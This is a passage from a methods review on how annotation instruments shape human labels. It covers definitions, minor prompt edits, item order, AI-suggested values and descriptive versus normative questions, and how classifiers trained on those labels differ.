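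The definitions shifted average ratings but did not make the ratings consistent. Wessel and colleagues had several people rate 15% of the combinations of article and definition. Among people given the same definition, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.56 for political bias. Across all four kinds of bias, two people with the same definition typically differed by 1.36 points. When only one person rates an article, the rating will often depend more on who that person is than on which definition they read.

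Wessel and colleagues also tested whether politics or attitudes to gender explained the ratings, and put any such effects at no more than 0.10 scale points. If that limit applies to each step of their eight-point political scale, ratings from the most liberal and most conservative participants could still differ by up to 0.7 points.

Detail seems to help when it decides cases that annotators would otherwise decide for themselves. This may explain why longer definitions of media bias raised alpha only from 0.35 to 0.40, while Röttger and colleagues' guidelines had a strong effect. The long definitions deliberately left out borderline cases and counterexamples, whereas guidelines for moderators exist largely to settle such cases. Wessel and colleagues also cite Ross and colleagues (2017), who found that giving people a definition of hate speech did not improve agreement, in line with the result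 for the short definition above.

### Minor changes to a prompt

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested much smaller changes. Language models are called brittle when trivial edits to a prompt change their answers. The researchers gave people the same edits to see whether their answers would change too.

Prolific users born and living in the United States rated how offensive a text is on five levels, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and chose the emotion in a text from 13 options. Each task had a base prompt and nine variants. Ten people labeled each text under each prompt. Each person saw one prompt per task, repeated before each of 20 texts and two attention checks.

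Before the experiment, Li and colleagues divided the variants into "neutral" ones, which they expected not to change human answers, and "sensitive" ones. The table below groups them slightly differently, because the sensitive group includes both variants that change the prompt's meaning and variants that add a request, such as for a confidence score. Each cell gives the average divergence from the base prompt and the significance level of the test. A dash means the variant was not tested for that task.

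| Change | Kind | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in another order | Form | 0.32 (p < 0.05) | 0.29 (not significant) |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last option | Form | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Misspelled options | Form | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.34 (p < 0.01) |
| Options in capitals | Form | 0.30 (not significant) | 0.32 (not significant) |
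| New words for the options | Meaning | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.44 (p < 0.001) |
| Seven-point scale | Meaning | 0.35 (p < 0.001) | – |
| Added definitions | Meaning | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Request for a confidence score | Added request | 0.33 (p < 0.05) | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Request for an explanation | Added request | – | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Request to be careful | Added request | 0.30 (not significant) | 0.34 (p < 0.05) |

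### Why the divergences are so high

The average divergence for people is 0.32, and Li and colleagues gave 0.33 in a preprint that covered fewer variants. It would be a mistake to read either number as the size of the effect. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of answers, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and can't be negative, so chance differences never cancel out. They always push it up.

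Suppose ten people rate a text under the base prompt and divide 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 over the five levels. Ten others see a variant that has no effect at all, and they happen to divide 3, 2, 3, 1 and 1. The divergence is already 0.05, and its square root, which some software reports instead, is 0.22. When k options are in regular use and n people answer under each prompt, chance alone produces an average divergence of roughly

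(k − 1) / (4n)

For five options and ten people, that is 0.10, with a square root of 0.32. For the 100 answers per prompt that Li and colleagues drew from each language model, it would be 0.01, with a square root of 0.10. Chance could explain nearly all of the human average if the published scores are square roots, and it explains at least about a third if they are not.

The variant in the table that replaces "or" with "and" is a better benchmark than this formula. That change should make no difference, and the tests detected none, yet its divergences were 0.31 and 0.32. Most of the other variants are within 0.03 of those values, and only the new words for emotions, at 0.44, are well above them. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the high human average to the small samples. As with the layouts, repeating one condition with new people would have measured the chance level directly.

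### Checking the significance tests

The χ² tests are more informative than the divergences because they allow for chance. For each text, the test compares the counts of answers under the two prompts, and Li and colleagues then add the results over all texts. They assume the texts are independent, which is wrong because each person labeled 20 of them.

This matters less here than in a comparison of label shares. Suppose that the same ten people labeled the same 20 texts, and let ρ be the correlation between one person's deviations on two texts. Clustering leaves the expected value of the total unchanged but multiplies its variance by about 1 + 19ρ². The variance rises by 19% if ρ is 0.1 and doubles if ρ is 0.23, at which point a result that had reached only the 5% level is no longer significant. The counts are also too small for a common rule of thumb for χ² tests, which is to have at least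 five answers per option. Ten answers average two per option when there are five options, and fewer than one when there are 13. Researchers could avoid both problems by repeatedly shuffling annotators between the base prompt and the variant, keeping each person's answers together, and counting how often chance produces a difference this large.

Li and colleagues made 18 comparisons and mention no correction for multiple testing where they present the results. Eight were significant at the 5% level. About one would be significant by chance if no variant had any effect, so chance does not explain all eight. It may well explain some of them, especially because the nine comparisons in each task share one base group.

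The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, requires p below 0.05 / 18, or 0.0028. The results for the seven-point scale and the new words for emotions meet this threshold. Three other results are significant at the 1% level, but the published significance levels are too coarse to show whether they meet it too. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings, would keep all five. The results for the reversed order of the offensiveness levels, the request for a confidence score and the request to be careful reached only the 5% level, so they fail Bonferroni's correction and may also fail Benjamini–Hochberg.

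### Which shifts are artifacts

Four of the five more robust results come from changes in meaning. The variant with new words for emotions replaced "pride" with "self-respect", "boredom" with "monotony" and "relief" with "release". Li and colleagues classed these as synonyms, but a person can be proud of a medal without gaining self-respect, so people who chose differently were answering a different question. The added definitions of offensiveness also gave people a new criterion to consider, potential harm to individuals or groups.

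Comparing the seven-point scale with five verbal levels also requires a rule for matching them, and the rule itself can create a difference in the results. Suppose the answers are spread evenly over the seven points, and the researcher merges points 2 and 3 and points 5 and 6. The five resulting levels then hold 14%, 29%, 14%, 29% and 14% of the answers, whereas answers spread evenly over the five verbal levels would put 20% in each.

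Asking labelers to be careful or to give a confidence score does not fit neatly into either category. These requests leave the definition of each label unchanged but may make labelers think harder. If they do, the new labels could be better than the old ones, but checking this would require comparing both sets with an outside standard.

That leaves two effects that could be plain artifacts, one from reversing the offensiveness levels and one from misspelling the emotions. Reversing the levels is the purest change of form in the experiment, and survey research gives good reason to expect an effect, but the evidence for one is weak. Shuffling the 13 emotions had no detectable effect. The evidence for the misspelled emotions is stronger, although misspelling the offensiveness levels had no effect. Some of the misspellings may also have obscured the meaning, since "pride" became "pried", which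 is another word.

The divergences and χ² tests do not show the direction of a shift, so a developer who reverses the options cannot tell from them whether annotators will call more or fewer texts offensive. The label shares for each prompt would show this and make the results comparable with those of the layout experiments. Li and colleagues also warn that some people may have stopped reading the prompt once they knew the task. Annotators can skip a sentence of instructions but have to look at the options to answer, which may be one reason why new options had the most consistent effects.

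## Evidence on item order and suggested labels

The order of items and any suggested labels are part of the annotation instrument. Even an annotator who skips the instructions sees the earlier items, and any suggested label, before she labels the current one. By the fortieth tweet, she has some idea of what the batch is like, may be getting tired, and may still be thinking about the thirty-ninth.

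### From the first tweet to the fiftieth

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the tweets from the five-layout experiment to see whether a tweet's position in its batch affected its labels. The 3,000 tweets had been randomly divided into 60 batches of 50 and randomly ordered within each batch. The researchers used 44,550 annotations from 908 people and, for each label, fitted a straight line relating its probability to the tweet's position.

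Tweets shown later were less likely to be labeled hateful or offensive. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to be labeled hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. These declines hardly changed when Beck and colleagues controlled for annotator, condition or batch, one at a time. The researchers call the effects small and suggest fatigue or boredom as the likely cause.

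The main weakness is that all 15 annotators who worked on a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so no statistical control can separate the effect of a tweet's position from that of its content. With only 60 tweets at each position, those near the start could have happened to be nastier than those near the end, which would make the line slope down even if the annotators labeled the same way throughout.

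A standard error can allow for this kind of luck, but the printed ones apparently do not. The following check is this reference's own arithmetic. About 30% of the labels were "hateful", which gives a standard deviation of 0.458. Positions 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.43, and the square root of 44,550 is 211. If all the labels were independent, the standard error of the slope would be

0.458 / (14.43 × 211) = 0.00015

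which is the printed value. But each tweet has about 14.85 labels, all at the same position, so the design effect is 1 + 13.85 × ICC, where the ICC is the correlation between labels of the same tweet. The standard error grows by the square root of that factor.

| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Hate speech: standard error | Hate speech: t | Offensive language: standard error | Offensive language: t |
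|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as printed) | 1.0 | 0.00015 | −3.8 | 0.00016 | −5.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.00023 | −2.5 | 0.00025 | −3.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.00034 | −1.7 | 0.00036 | −2.5 |

The decline in hate speech labels stops being significant at an ICC of about 0.2, and the decline in offensive language labels at about 0.5. The agreement between layouts gives a rough estimate of the real ICCs. Across the ten pairs of conditions, alpha for the majority verdicts of three annotators averaged 0.53 for hate speech and 0.69 for offensive language. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of a single measurement, converts these into about 0.28 and 0.43 for single labels. With these values, t is about −1.7 for hate speech and −2.1 for offensive language, so the decline in hate speech labels could be chance and the decline in offensive language labels is only just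 significant.

When slopes were estimated separately for the two labels in each of the five layouts, all ten were negative, five of them significantly so. This doesn't establish that position caused the trend, because every layout had the same tweets in the same positions. If the trend came from which tweets happened to be placed early or late, it would have appeared in all ten slopes.

The original labels in the Davidson corpus offer a simple test, because annotators chose them before the tweets had these positions. If those labels also decline from position 1 to position 50, differences between the tweets explain at least part of the slope.

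Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test explanations such as contrast or learning because the order was fixed, and that failed randomization could have produced the slopes. They also note that the data cover only English tweets and American annotators, and end at the fiftieth tweet.

### The influence of the previous item

An item may also affect the label of the one right after it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing datasets using autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values in a series. Their basic model is

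Yᵢ,ₜ = β₀ + β₁Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Gold + η

where Yᵢ,ₜ is annotator i's answer to item t, Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the same person's previous answer, Gold is a reference answer for the current item and η is random noise. If annotators judged each item only on its merits, the previous answer would add nothing once the model knew the right one, and β₁ would be zero. A positive β₁ means that answers are drawn toward the previous one, as in assimilation or anchoring. A negative value means they are pushed away from it.

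The table gives β₁ for the annotators that Mathur and colleagues classed as good. The first two values come from logistic models and the others from linear ones, so the sizes of the first two are not directly comparable with the rest.

| Task | Response | Items per batch | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | Yes or no | 20 | −0.169 (p < 0.05) |
| Which of two events came first? | One of two | 10 | −0.567 (p < 0.001) |
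| Emotions in news headlines | Continuous scales | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 100-point slider | 100 | +0.030 (p < 0.001) |

On the first task, an item with a 50% chance of a "yes" when the previous answer was "no" has about a 46% chance when the previous answer was "yes". On the second task, the chance falls from 50% to 36%. For translations, a previous score one standard deviation higher raises the next by only 0.03 standard deviations.

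The result for event order depends heavily on which annotators are included. With all annotators, the coefficient β₁ was +0.198 and not significant, although the paper describes it as negative. Excluding annotators who gave the same answer to every item changed it to −0.511. This exclusion is reasonable because someone who always clicks the same button isn't responding to the previous item. However, it also removes careful annotators whose ten answers happened to match, which makes the coefficient more negative.

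The negative values could reflect contrast between successive items or the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who expects about half the answers to be "yes" becomes reluctant to answer "yes" several times in a row. Contrast depends on what the previous item was like, while the gambler's fallacy depends on how the annotator answered it, so a model that includes both the previous item's reference answer and the annotator's previous answer could help to separate them.

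Each annotator rated the headlines for six emotions and for overall positive or negative tone. Six other ratings therefore came between one rating of an emotion and the next, which may have weakened any influence of the first on the second.

The translation data show why a fixed order matters even when the average effect is small. In one annotator's scores, sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging 15 annotators' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 saw the sentences in the same order. The model used those averages as reference answers, so its control variable already included part of the effect, and its estimate of 0.030 is probably too low.

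Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every annotator a separate random order, so that order effects tend to cancel out. Suppose neighboring items shift an item's rating by amounts with a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging 15 ratings doesn't reduce the shift if every annotator sees the same order, but with 15 independent orders, the standard deviation of the average shift falls to about 1.5 points (6 / √15). Developers may want to consider the same precaution when they give LLM annotators several items in one prompt.

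A fixed order should not affect rankings of translation systems much, as long as each system has many sentences in random positions. It is more likely to distort the scores of individual sentences, which developers use to train automatic measures of translation quality.

### Accepting or correcting a suggestion

A suggested label could influence an annotator more directly than a neighboring item could, because it proposes an answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested which features of the task affect whether people accept wrong suggestions. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every screen stated a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and experts had already established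 the correct values.

They varied three features independently, which made eight conditions:

- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Annotators who rejected a suggestion either had to type the correct value or did not.
- Half of the annotators could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 payment, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The results come from the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right in every condition. Undercorrection means accepting a wrong suggestion, and overcorrection means rejecting a right one.

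Annotators rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type the correct value for each one they rejected. They accepted significantly more wrong suggestions, as survey research on avoiding follow-up questions would predict, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028).

An earlier draft in Beck's dissertation includes a full regression table, which gives some idea of the size of these effects. On the log-odds scale, the coefficient for typing on undercorrection is 0.106, with a standard error of 0.096. The model includes interactions, so this coefficient, which shows no clear effect, applies only to people who had no bonus offer and began with three correct suggestions. Averaged over all combinations of the other two features, the coefficient is 0.213, with a standard error of about 0.048. The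 averaged figures and the conversions below are this reference's own calculations.

Annotators misjudged about a third of the suggestions. At that rate, 0.213 corresponds to an increase of about 5 percentage points in the acceptance of incorrect suggestions. The same calculation gives a decrease of about 7 points in the rejection of correct ones.

Both figures come from a model that holds time spent on the task constant, which is questionable. According to the draft, people took longer when they had to type corrections, and slower annotators accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Holding time constant removes this benefit of requiring typed corrections, so the full increase in undercorrection is probably less than 5 points. Holding time constant may also explain why the difference in accuracy was significant in the simple comparison but not in the regression.

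Beck and colleagues say the typing requirement reduced engagement, but the higher accuracy and longer working time don't fit that well. Annotators seem to have needed more evidence before rejecting a suggestion. Some may have wanted to avoid the typing, while others may have looked for a better value, failed to find one and realized that the suggestion was right.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the suggestions are right. In this experiment most of the seven were wrong, so the 5-point increase in undercorrection roughly cancelled the 7-point fall in overcorrection. If 90% of suggestions were right and the two effects stayed the same, accuracy would rise by about 6 points (0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 5). To avoid the trade, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects.

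The other two features, the bonus and the first three suggestions, made no meaningful difference. Averaging the draft's coefficients in the same way suggests that neither changed undercorrection by more than about 3 points. The journal version, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), reports the same result for typing and again finds no meaningful effect from the other two.

Some of the annotators had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. In the draft's model, the half with more favorable views accepted wrong suggestions roughly 7 points more often than the other half. Because attitudes can't be randomly assigned, this difference may have other causes. The preprint and the journal version both describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. But in the draft's regression for undercorrection, the coefficient was 0.323 for attitudes and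 0.743 for the difference between Black and Asian American annotators.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of the design features. Annotators caught 82% of the misspelled values and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could catch only by understanding the rules. Only 21% of annotators responded correctly to one table where the suggestion was right but they needed technical knowledge to see why.

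Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included control groups in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. Suggestions from language models did not make people faster, but made them more confident in their work. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that, on subjective tasks, reviewing a model's suggestions can change the distribution of labels and affect any evaluation of the model that uses those labels.

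Beck and colleagues point out that annotators who see the same suggestion may agree only because they all accepted it.

### Fatigue, contrast and learning

Fatigue, contrast and learning can all change labels during a batch, but each requires a different kind of evidence. A record of item order can reveal gradual drift if each annotator had a different order, but it is much less useful for detecting contrast between neighboring items. In a random order, a tweet is as likely to follow a milder one as a nastier one, so contrast effects largely average out and leave no trend across the batch.

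Autocorrelation can detect the influence of neighboring items, but other processes can also produce it. An annotator who slowly becomes stricter will give similar answers to successive items even if no item affects the next. Mathur and colleagues controlled for position in the translation data and found that it made no difference, which is evidence against steady drift as the explanation there.

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence because the researcher controls what annotators see first. The best evidence for a contrast effect in labeling is still the 2022 experiment, where annotators judged the same tweets less harshly after seeing more hateful ones. In the emissions study, randomizing the AI's first three suggestions had no detectable effect on how annotators treated later ones. They could check each value against a table, so they may have had little need to rely on their first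 impression of the AI.

Fatigue is harder to test. In two of the five layouts in Beck and colleagues' order study, annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each question. The study's fitted lines show the share of each label at the start and end of each pass. Both passes had the same tweets in the same positions, so an unlucky draw of tweets cannot explain differences between the passes.

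| Label | First pass: start to end (%) | Second pass: start to end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 60 to 57 | 55 to 54 |
| Hate speech | 34 to 33 | 35 to 29 |

The offensive language labels look like a single decline over 100 screens, as would be expected from fatigue. For hate speech, the second pass began slightly higher than the first ended, which does not fit a single decline, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

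The results from the single-screen layout don't support a simple fatigue explanation either. Annotators in that layout saw half as many screens as those in the layouts with two screens per tweet, yet their use of the offensive language label declined about as steeply. Beck and colleagues infer that the number of tweets matters more than the number of screens. It's also unclear why fatigue would make annotators answer "no" more often, since "yes" took no more effort in the two-screen layouts. They may need to notice something objectionable before answering "yes", and notice less as they tire.

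Learning could produce the same decline. After reading 30 nasty tweets, an annotator may apply the definition of hate speech more strictly, or may have become used to nastiness. Applying the definition more strictly would probably make her labels better, and getting used to nastiness might make them worse, but researchers can't tell from the falling shares which happened unless they have a reference answer for each tweet.

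The best evidence that annotators learn as they work comes from the translation task. Among good annotators, the influence of the previous score fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think people were getting used to the scale, which came with almost no instructions. Annotators whose work had been rejected for poor quality did not improve in this way, and the previous score influenced them much more throughout.

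In the emissions task, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. The difference may also reflect practice, but the first three tables were always the same and may have been harder. The software did not record the order in which people saw the other seven, so nobody can check whether people continued to speed up or whether their accuracy changed.

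A rest break could help distinguish fatigue from learning. Researchers could show each annotator the tweets in a separate random order and give a random half of the annotators a break after the twenty-fifth tweet. The share of tweets labeled hateful should recover after the break if fatigue causes the decline, and stay low if annotators have learned to apply a stricter standard.

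## Classifiers trained on labels from different instruments

A difference between two sets of labels affects users only if a model learns it. Training on thousands of labels could average the difference out, or the model could reproduce it in its predictions. To find out which happens, Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each of their five screen layouts.

### One classifier for each layout

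Kern and colleagues divided the 3,000 tweets into 2,250 for training and 750 for testing, and used the same split for all five layouts. With three labels per tweet, each layout supplied 6,750 training labels and 2,250 test labels. They kept the three labels separate instead of taking the majority, so a tweet that two of three annotators called hateful entered the training data twice as "yes" and once as "no". This preserves disagreement but lowers the highest possible test score, because when a tweet's test labels conflict, any prediction contradicts at least one of them.

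The main classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers commonly fine-tuned (trained further) for such tasks. Kern and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older and much smaller type of neural network. Training results vary with the seed, a starting number that determines the random choices made during training, so they trained each model with ten seeds and reported the average.

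They measured performance with balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC (AUC for short). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "yes" labels that the model gets right and the share of "no" labels that it gets right. Plain accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare. If 30% of the labels are "hateful", a model that never predicts hate speech is right 70% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. AUC is based on the model's scores instead of its final yes or no answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example has a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, with ties counting as half. For both measures, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

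The table gives the BERT results on the combined test set, which contains the test labels from all five layouts.

| Training labels from | Offensive language: balanced accuracy | Hate speech: balanced accuracy | Offensive language: AUC | Hate speech: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one screen) | 0.772 | 0.690 | 0.846 | 0.806 |
| B (two screens, hate speech first) | 0.792 | 0.704 | 0.866 | 0.803 |
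| C (two screens, offensive language first) | 0.802 | 0.681 | 0.862 | 0.800 |
| D (two passes, hate speech first) | 0.797 | 0.701 | 0.857 | 0.801 |
| E (two passes, offensive language first) | 0.794 | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.794 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

Training on labels from the single screen (Condition A) gave the worst results for offensive language on both AUC and balanced accuracy. For hate speech, it gave the best AUC but came fourth out of five on balanced accuracy, although Kern and colleagues write that it gave the best results.

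*AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of slides, summarizes the experiment as a 2-point increase in balanced accuracy just from changing the instrument. "Increase" suggests that some layouts produce better labels, but the scores can't establish this because the test labels came from the same five layouts. A higher score means that a model predicts those annotators' answers better. Picking the best and worst layouts after seeing the results also exaggerates the difference a developer could expect.

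### When only the threshold moves

An instrument may make annotators more reluctant to say "yes" without changing how they rank the posts by severity. Suppose version 2 of a task lowers the log-odds of a "hateful" label by 0.5 for every post, and a separate model trained on each version's labels learns the probabilities correctly. The table shows eight invented posts, with an outside panel's verdicts as the reference.

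| Post | Panel's verdict | Model trained on version 1 | Model trained on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hateful | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Hateful | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Not hateful | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 4 | Hateful | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Not hateful | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 6 | Not hateful | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 7 | Not hateful | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 8 | Not hateful | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the model trained on version 1 flags four posts and the model trained on version 2 flags two. Predicted prevalence, the share of posts that a model flags, therefore falls from 50% to 25%. Both models rank the posts in the same order. Of the 15 pairs of a hateful and a harmless post, each model puts 14 in the right order, so AUC is 0.93 for both. Balanced accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.83 because the model trained on version 2 misses post 4, although it does not flag post 3. Lowering the cutoff for the version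 2 model to 0.38 would make both models flag the same posts.

The BERT results are consistent with some movement of this kind, since AUC varied less between layouts than balanced accuracy did. Thresholds are unlikely to explain all of the variation, because the AUC for offensive language still ranged over 2 points. Kern and colleagues do not report what share of tweets each model flagged, which would show the effect most directly. On a real platform, that share would determine how many posts moderators have to review.

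### Why matching the test to the training did not help

Kern and colleagues tested every combination of training and test layout and found no advantage when the two matched. The layout may still have affected the models, because a modest shift in the labels lowers accuracy very little.

Suppose that a proportion p of annotators would label a tweet offensive under one layout and a higher proportion q under another. An ideal model predicts the more common answer. Models trained on the two layouts then disagree only about tweets where p is below 50% and q is above it, and those are tweets on which annotators are almost evenly split anyway. If p is 48% and q is 53%, the model from the first layout predicts "no" and matches 47% of the second layout's labels, when "yes" would have matched 53%. If the tweets are spread evenly over all values of p and the shift is always δ, a share δ of the tweets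 is affected, with an average loss of δ on each:

loss of accuracy = δ × δ = δ²

Offensive language labels were about 7 percentage points more common in B than in A. By this formula, training on labels from the wrong layout would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point. Other differences between the sets of labels could easily hide an effect that small.

Some sets of test labels were harder to predict, whichever layout the training labels came from. For offensive language, the models scored below average on test labels from A, and lower on labels from D than on labels from E. Kern and colleagues again suggest fatigue in the second pass as a cause, but the models had no similar difficulty with the hate speech labels from E's second pass.

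Condition A's hate speech labels, by contrast, were the easiest to predict. One possible explanation, which is this reference's own, is that annotators who ticked a single box left out "offensive" inconsistently but used "hate speech" only for the clearest cases. Inconsistent omissions would make the offensive language labels harder to predict and worse to learn from, which fits the finding that models trained on A had the lowest scores for offensive language across all the test sets.

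### Agreement between the models

Two models can have equal scores and still flag different tweets, so Kern and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the models' predictions. For offensive language, it averages 0.71 across the four pairs that include the model trained on A, and 0.88 across the other six. For hate speech, it averages 0.79, and no layout differs clearly from the others. These values are higher than the agreement between annotators' majority verdicts in different layouts (0.69 and 0.53 on average), probably because a model combines thousands of labels, instead of the three behind each majority verdict.

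A difference in threshold can account for part of the disagreement between A and the rest. If one model flags 52% of tweets and another flags the same tweets plus another 7% of all tweets, alpha is 0.86 even if they rank every tweet identically. An alpha of 0.71 would require a gap of about 14 points or some difference in ranking. As with the labels, the missing baseline is the agreement between two models trained on labels from different annotators who used the same layout.

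Kern and colleagues also plotted learning curves, which show how performance changes as the training set grows, by adding the training data in steps of 1% and testing a model at each step. The curves for offensive language were similar. For hate speech, Conditions A, C and E stood out, and models trained on E needed more data to reach acceptable performance. This evidence is weaker than the main results because, to save computing time, they trained only one model for each size and layout. A smoothed line reduces the noise from individual runs, but each training set includes all the earlier batches, so an unlucky selection at the start would affect the whole first part of a curve.

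### Seeds, annotators and chance

The published results are averages over ten seeds, without standard deviations. It is still possible to work out how variable the individual runs would have to be for seeds alone to produce the differences. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and the layouts make no difference, the averages of ten runs have a standard deviation of s / √10. The highest and lowest of five such averages will typically differ by

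2.33 × s / √10 = 0.74 × s

For noise alone to produce the ranges in balanced accuracy, s would have to be about 4 points for offensive language, where the range is 3.0 points, and about 3 points for hate speech. Both values are high for fine-tuned BERT models, unless some runs failed outright. The 1.2-point range in AUC for hate speech would require an s of only 1.6 points, so it may well be noise.

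The LSTM results offer another check, although the balanced accuracy columns in their table mistakenly repeat BERT's AUC values. The columns headed AUC may contain the LSTMs' balanced accuracy, because their hate speech values correlate strongly with BERT's balanced accuracy across the five layouts (0.95) but only weakly with its AUC (0.19). If so, the same sets of hate speech labels produced better or worse results in two very different models, which random seeds alone would be unlikely to cause. The results for offensive language were less consistent, as Condition D gave the LSTMs their lowest score but BERT its second-highest balanced accuracy.

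Training with more seeds cannot remove the effect of chance in who labeled the tweets. All the models for one layout learned from the same 180 or so annotators, and if those people happened to be unusually consistent, every seed would benefit. Researchers could account for this by shuffling annotators between conditions, as with the edited prompts, and retraining the models after each shuffle. The choice of 750 test tweets also affects the scores. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes an established way to measure that effect by resampling the test set many times and recalculating the scores.

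BERT is now an old model, and as of October 2026 no one appears to have published a repeat of the classifier experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven large language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. They studied the labels and the resulting prevalence estimates, not classifiers trained on the labels. Eckman's slides on the original study list a repeat with images as a next step.

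### Asking about features or about violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made a larger change to the instrument and used image classifiers to test whether a system that enforces a rule can learn from labels that only describe what is there. They invented four rules, each forbidding anything with at least one of three features.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | How much more often feature labels implied a violation |
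|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meal | High sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Large; poorly groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

In the descriptive condition, annotators never saw the rule. They answered yes or no for each feature, and Balagopalan and colleagues counted the object as a violation if any answer was yes. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, decided whether the object broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision. Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, and each object received 20 labels in each condition. The annotators were 3,373 people in the United States and Canada, recruited through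 Mechanical Turk.

Annotators who judged violations directly were more lenient in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. For 11 of the 12 features, they were also less likely to mark the feature as present.

The signed differences in the table are a more reliable measure of the gap than the average absolute difference per object, which Balagopalan and colleagues also report. That average is about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. But with 20 labels in each condition, chance alone produces an average absolute difference of 10 to 13 points when between 20% and 50% of annotators see a violation. In the signed differences, chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. Only 3.5% of individual comments had significantly different labels at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, compared with 37.8%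 of meals and 63.3% of the more contentious meals.

Balagopalan and colleagues also did not properly randomize which annotators worked on which condition. They released batches of work for one condition after another and barred anyone who had worked on one condition from the others in that setting, so who saw which version depended partly on who was looking for work at the time. Controlling for demographics did not remove the difference, but they had demographic data for only some of the annotators.

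Clustering of labels by annotator can't explain the larger gaps. About 250 people produced the 40,000 meal labels in each condition, roughly 160 each. Even if differences between annotators accounted for 20% of the variance, a 15-point gap would be about seven standard errors, assuming that each person gave a similar number of labels.

### Why people judged violations more leniently

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. To test whether people interpret "high skin exposure" differently once they know that the clothes are for an office, they added a condition with the context but not the rule. Its labels still differed from the normative ones. In checks on part of the data, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did putting the question about the rule before or after the questions about features.

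They favor the explanation that annotators give the benefit of the doubt. A wrong finding of violation could hurt someone, whereas a wrong description does no harm, so people may want stronger evidence before finding a violation. If so, the instrument has changed the threshold, as in the eight-post example.

The way the descriptive labels combine could also contribute. Annotators answer three questions about each object, and a single "yes" counts as a violation. If each answer has a 5% chance of being a mistaken "yes", an object with none of the features will be labeled a violation 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Combining answers can't explain why annotators in the normative condition also marked single features less often. But they had usually just said whether the object broke the rule, and someone who has said "no violation" has a reason to deny the features too.

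### Models that enforce the rule more harshly

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained two classifiers for each setting, one on the descriptive labels and one on the normative labels. They used ResNet-50 for the images and ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, for the comments. They tested both classifiers in each pair on predicting normative labels for the same set of objects, none of which were used in training.

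Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate in every setting and had higher false-positive rates, meaning that they more often flagged violations where the annotators had not. A company that trained its moderation system on answers to "does this contain obscene language?" would enforce its own rule more harshly than people who had read the rule. The results for comments are the least certain, because scores varied so much between runs that the difference in accuracy was not significant for some models in a paired test.

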